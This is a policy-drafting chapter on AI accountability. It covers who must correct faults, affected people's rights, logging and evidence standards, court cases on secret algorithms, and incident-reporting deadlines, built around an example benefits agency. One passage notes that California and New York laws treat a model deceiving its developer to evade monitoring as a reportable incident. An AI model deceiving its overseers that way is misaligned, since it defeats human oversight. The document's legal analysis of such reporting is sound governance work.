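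Whoever must correct a fault can follow every step and still decide badly, so the person or body hearing the appeal needs the power to reconsider the decision itself. All 14 of Poudyal's cases were at the lowest level of autonomy, perhaps only because the universities had not yet written rules for more autonomous AI, so the study has no example of structured discretion working at higher levels.

### The power to carry out a correction

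A corrector can have clear criteria and a good procedure and still be unable to change anything. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, addresses this in a review of 72 works on countries' control over AI and on how institutions learn. Tran proposes the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's capacity to connect a well-supported challenge to a decision that can change what it does. This takes four things:

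1. a route for recording the evidence;
2. access to a responsible authority;
3. a reasoned response that is open to review;
4. the practical power to carry out the response.

The first three overlap with Poudyal's conditions. The fourth is harder to establish from documents, as Tran illustrates with two imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend an AI system, but the hospital cannot safely provide the service without it and so needs a fallback. In the other, the hospital could easily switch to a different system, but nobody is obliged to consider a complaint, so it needs somebody with a duty to decide.

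A checker can look for evidence of a fallback. Tran suggests a tested transfer to another system, a funded continuity plan, and staff who still have the necessary skills. A contractual right to leave a supplier is weaker evidence, because an organisation may have no practical way to use it.

Conversely, people who can see a fault often have no power to correct it. Tran cites research on companies' AI ethics staff, who may recognise risks but have no say in the decision, and who may suffer personally for raising those risks. An advisory panel is in a similar position if its findings never reach the people who control contracts. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same mismatch in whole organisations, which can be formally responsible for an AI system without the operational authority to govern it. Making someone in this position responsible for correcting faults may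 do little more than decide in advance who gets blamed.

The best evidence of authoritative corrigibility is a record that follows one complaint to an identified decision-maker, and then to a change or a reasoned refusal. An institution can keep a system after a review, even if someone has complained, provided that it records its reasons and safeguards and can revisit the decision. Cancelling a system does not prove that the institution listened to complaints, since the real cause may have been a budget cut.

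Tran's account is a proposal drawn from other literature. Institutions with all four elements plausibly correct more faults, but Tran does not test this.

### Who can demand a correction

A corrector who has every necessary power may still do nothing until somebody insists. In November 2026, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, proposed putting four questions to any law, policy or plan on AI:

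- Whom does the AI affect?
- What harm does anyone keep track of?
- Where can a person complain?
- Who has the authority to put the decision right?

The first two concern what the government knows. An agency might answer both by listing every AI system it runs, but the list could still be of no use to someone whose benefits have stopped. The last two concern what that person can do about it.

Gaikwad and colleagues also separate two kinds of obligation that can be worded identically. An agency duty binds a public body, and only that body's own chain of command can enforce it. An affected-person right is an entitlement that the person subject to a decision can invoke. For example, two checkers could easily agree that an agency had broken the rule "The agency must tell claimants when AI has flagged them". But if the rule creates only an agency duty, the agency's own managers decide what to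 do next, and they may prefer not to draw attention to the failure.

### North Carolina's duty to give notice

Gaikwad and colleagues tested their approach on North Carolina, which has published an unusually full record of its plans for AI. They read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states, 31 from North Carolina and one from each of the other states. They used language models to sort passages by theme, but people checked the results and made every judgement about legal force. They also interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body. Five interviews took place before the Council's "Roadmap" came out in July 2026, and four afterwards.

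They found that North Carolina had started with measures for tracking its own AI. Agencies must keep inventories of their systems and monitor them, and an executive order of September 2025 told every cabinet agency to set up an oversight team. For people affected by the AI, the closest thing to a protection was a duty in the *North Carolina Government Responsible Use of AI Framework*, under which an agency using AI "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted". But the framework also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state. An affected person who never received a notice could show that the agency had failed in its duty, but could not use the framework to make it comply.

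As of 8 September 2026, Gaikwad and colleagues had found no AI-specific right in force to challenge or correct a decision by the state. People did have more general rights, such as the right of public assistance applicants in North Carolina to appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, and then a court. An appeal could get a claimant's money back whether an AI or a clerk made the error. But someone who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to question its role, which is one argument for a right to an explanation.

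The state has given people stronger rights in other areas. Under a 2024 law on AI-generated sexual images, someone who appears in a realistic fake can sue for damages and for an order to destroy the image. That law covers all four questions, but it targets individual offenders. When the state's own AI is at fault, the agencies involved mostly receive recommendations.

The Roadmap makes 25 of these recommendations, each with an owner and a completion date. It proposes a channel for public feedback by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027, and a staff member in each cabinet agency to handle accountability concerns by December 2027. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "implementation handoff", meaning that the plan specifies who will act and when. The Roadmap lacks "enforcement handoff" for the state's own systems because it does not identify the statute, budget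 line, agency rule or contract clause that would turn a recommendation into a right. One Council member contrasted the Roadmap's recommendations with the mandates in the budget.

This may be an early stage. The governor could order agencies to make inventories without going through the legislature, but a right to sue would need a new law, and two bills with enforcement provisions have been stuck in committee since 2025. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that visible measures could build public trust before any real protection exists, though they do not accuse officials of using inventories as a substitute for rights. They suggest checking whether each recommendation leads to a binding provision by the dates the Roadmap sets.

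The study covers one state in depth and uses a single report from each of the others, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. A law outside its collection might fill some of the gaps. The study also did not include interviews with residents who had been subject to the state's AI.

They also accept that an agency duty can work without a private right. There are options in between, such as the law Colorado passed in May 2026 to replace its earlier AI law. It entitles consumers to notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. This spares people the cost of going to court, but leaves them dependent on the attorney general's priorities.

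The type of instrument also affects how long a protection lasts. In 2024 a US federal memorandum required agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement removed both requirements in April 2025. A legislature can also repeal a right, but it usually takes longer.

### When no single person can complain

Individual rights work poorly when a harm is spread across many people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to democratic processes.

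Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because investors care about harms that could cost the company money, and no single person can hold a company to account for a harm that falls on everyone. They suggest that public authorities could hold companies to account instead. The data fit their explanation but do not prove it.

The benefits agency needs both kinds of demand. A claimant can complain about one suspension but is unlikely to know that staff confirm every wrong flag, so an outside body should be able to demand a correction to the whole system.

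### When several organisations each control a part

Naming who must correct a fault is harder when no organisation controls the whole system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain in which one company develops a model, others adapt it for a particular purpose, and an organisation such as a bank, which the AI Act calls the deployer, then uses it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know about those weaknesses, partly because its suppliers treat them as confidential. Some faults also appear only when the parts are combined, even if every company made reasonable choices.

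Organisations in this chain have a poor view of anything beyond their own contractual partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes up Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues' term for this limit, the "accountability horizon". In recruitment, employers and software vendors can each claim to comply with the rules while their combined system discriminates, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). The paper recommends that each party document what it contributed, including training data and configuration.

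A simple response is to hold the organisation that uses the AI responsible for the result. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, reasoning that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output bears responsibility.

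Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, finds that courts have so far treated harm from AI as the responsibility of the companies that develop and deploy it. Petrin recommends placing duties directly on the organisation, because it may be impossible to trace the harm to one employee's mistake.

This makes somebody answerable for the fault, but the organisation may still be unable to repair it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording an organisation as a system's owner does not make the organisation responsible for layers it cannot control. Under the AI Act, some responsibility follows control, since a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

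Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, but extend some of it to suppliers according to what they know and can control. Contracts are one way to do this. The UK's financial regulator requires firms that outsource important work to make sure that their suppliers disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and open their data and premises to inspection. IT suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect more resistance from suppliers of AI agents, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

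The other way is to regulate suppliers directly, as the UK can now do when a supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. This covers the companies that can fix the fault, but a global supplier could face conflicting duties in different countries. Microsoft, which supplies AI, funded the research behind these proposals.

The affected person should not have to work out how organisations divide responsibility for a fault. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that victims must know where to take a complaint even if several organisations share the liability. One party should probably be responsible for correcting the fault and dealing with the affected person, with enforceable claims on everyone else in the chain.

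The deployer is usually the natural choice, because it makes the decision about the person and can at least stop using the AI. Reed and colleagues note that Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system may present a risk. Suspension helps only if the deployer can manage without the system, as Tran's first hospital shows.

### The benefits agency's corrector

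Suppose an outside company supplies the agency's AI. The drafter has four candidates for corrector. The supplier can change the AI but cannot pay claimants. The staff who confirm flags can reject a flag, but they would be correcting their own mistakes. The agency's director has all the necessary powers but is too remote to deal with individual suspensions. The drafter therefore chooses the Head of Claims Review, on condition that the director delegates the powers that the job needs. To the policy's quarterly standard for rejecting flags, the drafter adds this clause:

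> The Head of Claims Review must correct every wrongful suspension that follows a flag, whoever discovers it, and every failure to meet the quarterly standard. A suspension is wrongful if the claimant was entitled to the money. After a failed quarter, the Head must choose the measures most likely to meet the standard in the next one. The Head needs no further approval to restore payments, change how staff check flags or stop using the AI. The supplier must correct the AI when the Head instructs it to. A claimant whose payment stops after a flag may require the Head to review the suspension, and the ombudsman may require the Head to correct a failure to meet the standard. The Head must answer both in writing, with a decision and reasons. The claimant may appeal to the benefits tribunal, which can order the agency to pay. The ombudsman may refer the Head's answer to the minister, who can overrule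 it.

The words "whoever discovers it" protect claimants who never complain. At present, caseworkers would find about 30 wrongful suspensions in their quarterly sample, and the Head would have to restore those payments without being asked.

The two faults need different treatment. The benefit rules settle whether a claimant was entitled to the money, so the Head has no discretion over that. A failed quarter could have many causes, so the Head has structured discretion over the remedy. Two checkers might disagree about which measures were "most likely" to work, but they should agree on whether the Head chose any and gave reasons. The minister can overrule a poor choice.

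The clause would have a serious weakness if it existed only in the agency's policy, because a policy cannot bind the supplier or give the tribunal new powers. It would then be much like North Carolina's duty to give notice. Each part needs an instrument that makes it binding:

| Part of the clause | What makes it binding | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Head's duties and powers | The agency's policy and the director's written delegation | The director |
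| The supplier's duty to correct the AI | The supply contract | The agency |
| The claimant's right to a review and an appeal | The benefits regulations | The claimant, through the tribunal |
| The ombudsman's power to demand a correction | The ombudsman's statute | The ombudsman, through the minister |

The agency can arrange the first two, although the supplier may charge more for the new duty. The other two depend on the minister and parliament. Until they act, claimants can rely only on the agency's duty and any general rights of appeal they already had. The policy should therefore name the regulations and the statute that need amending, so that anyone can check later whether they have been amended.

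The Head's power to stop the AI also has to be usable. If nobody at the agency remembers how to select claims for checking without it, the Head will be very reluctant to switch it off. The drafter therefore requires the agency to keep a team of caseworkers who can select claims by hand, and to have them practise once a year.

Finally, claimants can use their right only if they know about it. The letter that tells them their payment has stopped must mention that AI flagged the claim and explain how to reach the Head of Claims Review.

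## Specifying what evidence must exist and who can see it

The benefits agency's Head of Claims Review now has to restore wrongly stopped payments, and the ombudsman can demand an answer when staff miss the quarterly standard. Neither can do much without records. The drafter has to specify what the agency records, when, in what form and for how long, and who may read it. Adding "the agency logs all AI decisions" to the policy would not be enough, because a log of every decision can still omit the fact needed to settle a dispute.

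### What to record, and when

The EU AI Act leaves most of these choices open. Article 12, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system's everyday operation and its performance once it is on the market. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, and not for other high-risk systems, such as one that flags benefit claims. Logs for remote identification systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match.

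European standards should eventually add some detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still a confidential working document, and that the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. The paper also concluded that a high-risk AI agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is a good reason to record which version of the AI produced each decision.

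Software logs alone don't show what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, also warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and cover what they may decide, when they should step in, whom they can turn to, and what happened when the AI behaved abnormally.

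The agency should record each event as it happens, because an explanation that staff write after a complaint may describe what they should have done instead of what they did. The agency also needs a copy of the data the AI used. The claimant's file may change later, and without the copy nobody could reproduce the flag.

### Why a complete log can fail to answer the question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion of "evidentiary adequacy" for the records of AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions themselves. Under Janssen's definition, a record answers a yes-or-no question if some procedure, using only the record, gives the right answer in every case the question covers. A record therefore fails if two histories with different right answers would leave identical entries.

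Janssen's main example is a company with two AI agents. One may read confidential documents about a deal, and the other may message the company's traders. The log lists two permitted actions, a document read and then a message sent. The company has broken the rules only if information from the documents reached the traders, but the log would look the same either way.

To answer a question like this, a record must label events and link them. The labels, which Janssen calls "typing", put events into legally relevant categories, such as "confidential document". The links record the relations between events on which the answer depends, such as where the information in a message came from, or whether someone's authority was still valid when they used it. A tamper-evident log proves that nobody altered the entries, but neither that proof nor recording more events of the same kind supplies a missing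 label or link.

At the benefits agency, a tribunal might ask whether a member of staff could have prevented a particular suspension. Here are two logs of the same case:

| Event | Log that fails | Log that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 4 March, 10:02: AI flags claim 4471 | 4 March, 10:02: AI flags claim 4471 and proposes stopping the payment due on 5 March |
| Review | 10:15: user 27 confirms | 10:03: user 27, a claims reviewer with authority to reject flags since 1 February, opens the file. 10:15: user 27 confirms |
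| Suspension | 10:15: payment stopped | 10:15: payment stopped because user 27 confirmed. Reviewers can reverse this until 18:00 |

The first log would look the same whether the reviewer had full power to reject the flag or was a trainee whose screen only had a "confirm" button. The tribunal can answer its question from the second log because it records the reviewer's authority and the time they had to use it.

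The second log does not prove that the reviewer read the file carefully or that the entries are true. Janssen presents the criterion as necessary for answering such questions, not as sufficient for good oversight. The criterion also applies only to findings about specific events, so it does not cover qualities such as fairness that depend on a pattern across many cases. The agency's quarterly standard also depends on a pattern, but checkers calculate the result from facts about single flags, so they need an adequate record of each one.

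Janssen's argument rests mostly on logic. It defines a bare log as one without labels or links, so the bare log's failure is unsurprising. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion is trivial if the logs organisations keep already have both features. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases with a bare log, a log with links, or a log with both links and labels. It had no results as of July 2026. The criterion is still a useful check on a draft. The drafter can list the questions a tribunal might ask and check, for each one, whether the record could look the same whatever the answer.

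Janssen also applies the criterion to the AI Act. A bare log may satisfy Article 12, but it cannot serve as evidence that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible. The Act does not prescribe a format that would provide this evidence.

### How long to keep it

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. That could mean much longer than six months, but the phrase gives two checkers little basis for agreeing on how long.

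Both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the supplier of the agency's AI stores all the logs on its own computers, the agency may be obliged to keep few of them. The supplier would have its own duty to keep logs, but that would not necessarily give the agency access to them. The drafter has to deal with this in the supply contract.

However, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not let organisations keep personal data for longer than they need it. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. An agency that wants to keep records for longer should be able to say why, and the time limit for appeals is an obvious reason.

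### What different kinds of access can show

The record has four possible readers: whoever corrects mistakes, the person affected by a decision, a regulator or ombudsman, and the public. Whoever corrects a mistake needs the whole file. The affected person mainly needs to understand and challenge one decision, while the public can judge the system from overall figures. A regulator may have to examine the AI itself, and what the regulator can find out depends on the kind of access it has.

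Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four kinds of access for auditors.

| Access to | What an auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether some groups are over- or under-represented, and how carefully the developer handled the data | How the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce very different models |
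| Training procedure | What the developer told the model to optimise | How the finished model behaves |
| Model "skeleton" (the design without its learned values) | What goes in, what comes out, and how the parts connect | How the finished model behaves |
| Trained model | How this particular system responds to inputs | Why the developer built it this way, and whether it followed good practice |

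Inspecting the training procedure can still expose a bad decision early. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. It was 2019 before the company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify or drop the weighting.

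But only access to the trained model gives direct evidence of what the system does. Cen and Alur therefore argue that every auditor should at least have "black-box" access, which means submitting inputs of their choice and seeing the outputs. They compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Black-box access reveals less about the developer's technology than other kinds of access, works before the system goes into use, and lets auditors reuse the same test on different systems.

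With black-box access, the ombudsman could submit the same invented claim twice, changing only the claimant's address. A different result would show that the address can affect flags, but not why the developers included addresses or whether staff notice the problem. Cen and Alur write that these audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the supplier lets the ombudsman test the version and settings that the agency uses.

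How much access an auditor needs depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, much as a criminal court presumes innocence. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor needs enough access to show that it doesn't; if the law presumes the opposite, the organisation has to produce evidence that it does. If a requirement doesn't state the presumption, it is unclear which side loses when a record is missing.

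### The Houston teachers' lawsuit

A case about schoolteachers in Texas made the ability to check a score a legal test. From 2011, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, SAS software that compared their students' progress in standardised tests with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas issued its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* in May 2017.

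SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from the teachers and the district. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. It did give teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their linked students, so someone checking only for documents might well have found the district transparent.

The court applied a stricter test. Under earlier case law, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason "in sufficient detail" to "show any error that may exist". The court therefore asked whether teachers could use the information they had to find a mistake in their scores. The district admitted that any attempt to replicate a score would fail. The teachers' expert could not replicate the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would.

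A mistake would also have been hard to correct. The district had told teachers that changing one person's information meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. The court concluded that nobody could verify one score without the data used to calculate all of them.

It relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the appeal court held that this was not enough and overturned their dismissals. The case strongly supports keeping the evidence behind a decision for as long as anyone can challenge it.

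The district objected that teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The court agreed, but held that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. If a public body uses a secret algorithm that is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it, without exposing the secrets.

The court let the teachers' claim about fair procedure proceed without deciding it, and dismissed their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. It held that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Its test of transparency therefore covered whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, not their construct validity.

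In October 2017, the Houston school district settled a lawsuit with the teachers' union over value-added scores (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge (AFT, *Federal Suit Settlement*).

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

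A European case was about understanding a result, rather than checking one as in the Houston case. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

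The earlier stages show how hard this phrase was to apply. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had not given CK meaningful information. When she tried to enforce that decision, the City of Vienna refused because it thought the company had already done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since. The information CK did receive even suggested that her credit was very good.

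An expert appointed by a Vienna court proposed the minimum information the company should disclose, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her verify all this, the company would also have to list scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used in the automated decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

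This gives checkers some definite grounds for failing an explanation. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), soon told the credit industry that a general description would probably not be enough either, because the explanation must relate to the individual case. It added that it could fine companies that did not comply. Checkers may still disagree about whether an explanation is "intelligible", but they can easily see whether it mentions the person's own data.

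The Court of Justice also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance, as an Austrian provision had generally done.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes how an Austrian court applied this procedure in May 2025 to a separate complaint against a credit agency. The agency claimed its method was secret but never identified the secrets or submitted them for review, despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide the information. The complainant's scores emerged only during the proceedings, after the agency had claimed to have none.

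The benefits agency might argue that this right does not cover it, because the GDPR provision concerns decisions based solely on automated processing and its staff confirm every flag. That argument looks weak if the staff never reject a flag. Article 86 of the AI Act (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*) avoids this problem by letting a person ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision based on its output, even if a human made the decision. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A drafter can make this requirement more precise by borrowing the Court's suggestion about different data.

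### Fixing evidence duties before purchase

An agency that has already bought its AI may find that the supplier has no duty to provide any of this evidence. It has much more bargaining power before it signs the contract. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that public bodies often leave such matters to the supplier, and propose turning each principle into a requirement and then into a clause. The clauses can take three forms:

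- mandatory requirements, such as a log of every recommendation and final decision;
- evaluation criteria, which favour bidders whose explanations are easier to use;
- acceptance conditions, which the system must pass before it goes into service.

For transparency, the buyer should specify what the system must explain, to whom, and at what stage. For accountability, the contract can cover logging of inputs, outputs and reasons; the model version; who is responsible for each action; and auditors' access to the records. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend rules for approving updates, because an AI may change after it passes its acceptance test.

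The acceptance test is the most useful of these for a drafter. The agency could run 20 invented claims through the system and ask a caseworker to reconstruct each decision from the log alone. If the caseworker could not, the agency would refuse delivery. Abbasi and colleagues have not tried their approach on a real purchase, and a small agency may struggle to get a large supplier to agree to such terms.

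Public buyers may have a legal duty to examine what they buy. The think tank Chatham House describes a 2020 case in which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The police had bought the software from a private company without taking all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that it had no racial or gender bias. There was no evidence of bias, but the police had still failed in their equality duty. The court held that the supplier's commercial confidentiality did not reduce that duty.

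### Objections to disclosure

Suppliers worry most about trade secrets. The usual answer is tiered access, in which each reader sees only what they need. Claimants receive an explanation of their own case, the regulator can test the system and read confidential documents, and the public sees overall figures. Black-box testing also reduces how much secret material anyone has to see. Laws differ on whether trade secrets must be disclosed. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law does not require businesses to disclose them in their risk assessments, whereas Chatham House reports that Italian courts let people who challenge public decisions demand the algorithm and its source code.

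Tiered access disadvantages claimants, who have to trust a regulator to examine evidence they cannot see. It works only if the regulator has the skills to examine that evidence and is independent of the agency.

Privacy is a stronger objection in some ways, because a detailed log of benefit claims contains information about people's health, income and families, and about how individual staff work. The agency can reduce the risk by leaving out data that is unlikely to be needed to answer questions, replacing names with codes for most readers, and deleting records on a fixed date. It should still keep records, because without them claimants would have nothing to base an appeal on.

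Disclosure also raises security concerns, because detailed information about a system could help hackers, and people who know exactly what triggers a flag could avoid it. These concerns justify withholding the full method from the public, but not withholding information from claimants about their own cases. Chatham House describes SyRI, a Dutch system that predicted how likely people claiming social security were to commit fraud. The government refused to reveal how it used their data, which made its decisions extremely difficult to challenge. In 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using the system, finding that the law behind it did not adequately balance its benefits against the intrusion into private life.

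The amount of extra work depends mostly on how much people have to write. Software can record times, versions and data automatically, but only the reviewer can give a reason. If writing it took two minutes per flag, the agency would need about 33 extra hours of staff time a month for its 1,000 flags. That seems a small amount of time when 50 people a month wrongly lose their benefits.

### The benefits agency's evidence clause

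The drafter starts with the questions that people must be able to answer from the record. Which facts led to the flag? Could the reviewer have rejected it, and why didn't they? Did the flag cause the suspension, and has the agency repaid the money?

The retention period depends on how long a challenge can take. Suppose a claimant has one year to appeal, the tribunal can take another year, and the ombudsman may need a third to investigate. The agency should then keep the record of each suspension for three years. If staff reject a flag, the claimant loses nothing and has no reason to appeal, so the record is needed only for the quarterly checks, and one year is enough. Both periods exceed the AI Act's minimum.

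> For every flag, the agency must record the claim, the version of the AI, a copy of the data it used, the condition of entitlement in doubt, and the facts that led to the flag. It must also record the reviewer's name, their authority to reject the flag, the latest time at which they could prevent a suspension, when they opened the file and when they decided, their decision, and the reason. It must record any suspension and the decision that caused it, and any later review, its result, and the date of any repayment. The agency must record all of this as it happens, and link each entry to the event that led to it. The Head of Claims Review may read every record. When a payment stops, the agency must tell the claimant which facts led to the flag, why the reviewer confirmed it, and what change in those facts would have prevented it. Claimants may also obtain the rest of their own record. The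 ombudsman may read every record and the supplier's technical documents, and may run test claims through the version of the AI in use. Each quarter, the agency must publish the numbers of flags, rejections, suspensions and repayments, and the results of the quarterly sample. Anyone who withholds information from a claimant as confidential must identify it and submit it to the benefits tribunal, which decides how much the claimant may see. The agency must keep records of suspended claims for three years after the suspension and records of other flags for one year, or longer while a review, appeal or investigation is open. In the quarterly sample, a flag with no recorded decision counts as a mistake by staff.

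The last sentence determines whom a missing record counts against. Without that sentence, staff who confirmed a wrong flag could improve their results by not recording the decision.

The agency can find out what change would have prevented a flag by rerunning the claim with one fact altered at a time. To do this, it needs the supplier to keep each version of the AI in working order for three years. The supply contract must require this, give the agency ownership of the logs, and give the ombudsman access for testing. Like the corrector's clause, new powers for the ombudsman and the tribunal need changes to the law.

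The agency can test the clause before adopting it by having someone from another department try to answer the drafter's questions about ten recent suspensions, using only the records. If the agency's current log contains only flags, confirmations and times, that person will not be able to answer most of the questions.

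## Setting deadlines and penalties

The benefits agency's policy now requires the Head of Claims Review to correct every wrongful suspension, and the agency's records will show whether the Head has done so. But the Head could take a year over each correction without breaking the policy, and would face no penalty for never acting. The drafter still has to add a deadline and a penalty.

Many AI rules have neither deadlines nor penalties. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that regulate AI but host none of its leading developers, a group in which they include the European Union. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and almost every public body that evaluates AI in these places lacks the power to act on its findings.

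### What five texts require

Five texts in Europe and the United States set firm deadlines. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents". These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers the Act's fines and a separate power to order corrections.

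The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines in days for companies that sign it.

California's *SB 53* and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require "frontier" developers, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents". These include losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

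The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, that people share without the subject's consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the part that binds online platforms. The Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests (FTC, 2026).

| Text | Trigger | When the clock starts | Time allowed | What must be done | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
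|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Report it | National law decides; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if the AI Office supervises the system | National authorities or the AI Office |
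| EU AI Act, Article 79 | An authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act | The authority orders a correction | At most 15 working days | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | Removal from the market, besides any fine | National authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Send a first report | None for breaking the code; €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the Act | European Commission |
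| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report it | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | The developer determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours; 24 hours from discovery if death or serious injury is imminent | Report it | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general |
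| US Take It Down Act | Valid request to remove an intimate image | The request | 48 hours | Remove the image and known identical copies | $53,088 per violation | FTC |

When the EU sets a maximum fine as both an amount and a percentage, the higher one applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower one.

Two of these texts are not yet fully in effect. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it probably binds nobody before then.

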